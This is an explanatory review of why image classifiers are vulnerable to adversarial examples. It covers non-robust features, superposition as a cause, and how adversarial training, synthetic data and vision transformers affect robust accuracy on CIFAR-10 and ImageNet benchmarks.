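A second experiment removed fragile features from the training images. Ilyas and colleagues changed the pixels of an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as a chosen training image. A network trained normally on the resulting images had good clean accuracy and some robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

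On this account, changing the form of the boundary helps only when it stops the classifier from using the fragile features, as rounding does on black-and-white digits. The account also explains why attacks transfer between learning algorithms, since models trained for the same task tend to find the same useful patterns.

Some adversarial inputs don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A different learning algorithm could plausibly remove these bugs, because it would not have the same weights.

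Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a defence that blocks them may also lose information that people use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

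### Features that share directions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial inputs and possibly the main one.

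Suppose a trained network filters out any activation of a certain feature below 0.3, and 50 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 with it. If an attacker activates each of the 50 by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the first feature's activation, but together they add 0.5, which exceeds the threshold. Many small effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account, but here they are effects of the network's internal features.

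Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features shared directions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the unwanted overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust networks as in the robust ones.

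The attack took only one gradient step and aimed to increase reconstruction error, not to change a label. The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker, because Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in it. They compared versions of ResNet18 trained to withstand different attack budgets and found that sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's activations into features, reconstructed the more robust versions better. Less superposition would produce this result, but the measure is indirect and doesn't show that reducing superposition would make the classifier robust.

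If superposition is the cause, making the final decision boundary non-linear won't help much, because the interference has already happened in earlier layers. A non-linear design would have to suppress interference within those layers, represent fewer features or give them more dimensions. This explanation is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, since another network could learn useful features from perturbations that slightly activate many of them.

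### What has raised benchmark scores

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 of its robust models. The best model on CIFAR-10 labels 75.28 per cent of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, and 93.6 per cent without an attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy ranges from about 26 to 64 per cent. Like all attack results, these robust accuracies are upper limits on the true values.

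Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), come close to the CIFAR-10 record with 74.97 per cent, using a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should affect the others. Their experiments also help separate the effects of data, size and architecture. The first row of this table comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the rest from Wu and colleagues. All the results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

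| Change | Robust accuracy before and after | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training, wide residual network | 0.0%, 45.8% | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps |
| No synthetic images to 90 per cent synthetic, transformer | 56.9%, 73.8% | Projected gradient descent, 40 steps |
| Three times as much training, transformer | 71.3%, 72.5% | AutoAttack |
| Larger transformer, same number of training rounds | 71.3%, 72.2% | AutoAttack |
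| Large wide residual network to smaller transformer | 70.7%, 71.3% | AutoAttack |

Adversarial training accounts for the largest gain and extra data for the next largest. The full set of 50 million synthetic images came from a diffusion model, a program that generates images resembling those it learned from. Model size and training time matter more in combination. The larger transformer reached 74.97 per cent after five times as many training rounds, 3.7 points more than the smaller one in the table. The gains can't be added up, because the attacks and starting points differ, and every model in the last four rows had adversarial training.

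Changing the architecture added only about 0.6 points, although the transformer had a third as many parameters as the wide residual network. An earlier redesign of the wide residual network had added about 0.4 points. These differences depend on tuning. The transformer's clean accuracy was 94.35 per cent with the optimiser Wu and colleagues chose, but only 75.06 per cent with the usual one for wide residual networks. Both architectures are highly non-linear, so the comparison doesn't test a non-linear learning algorithm against a linear one.

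The best robust networks still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks. The CIFAR-10 record holder is 5.9 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary model. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary network with the same architecture, the robust version was on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.
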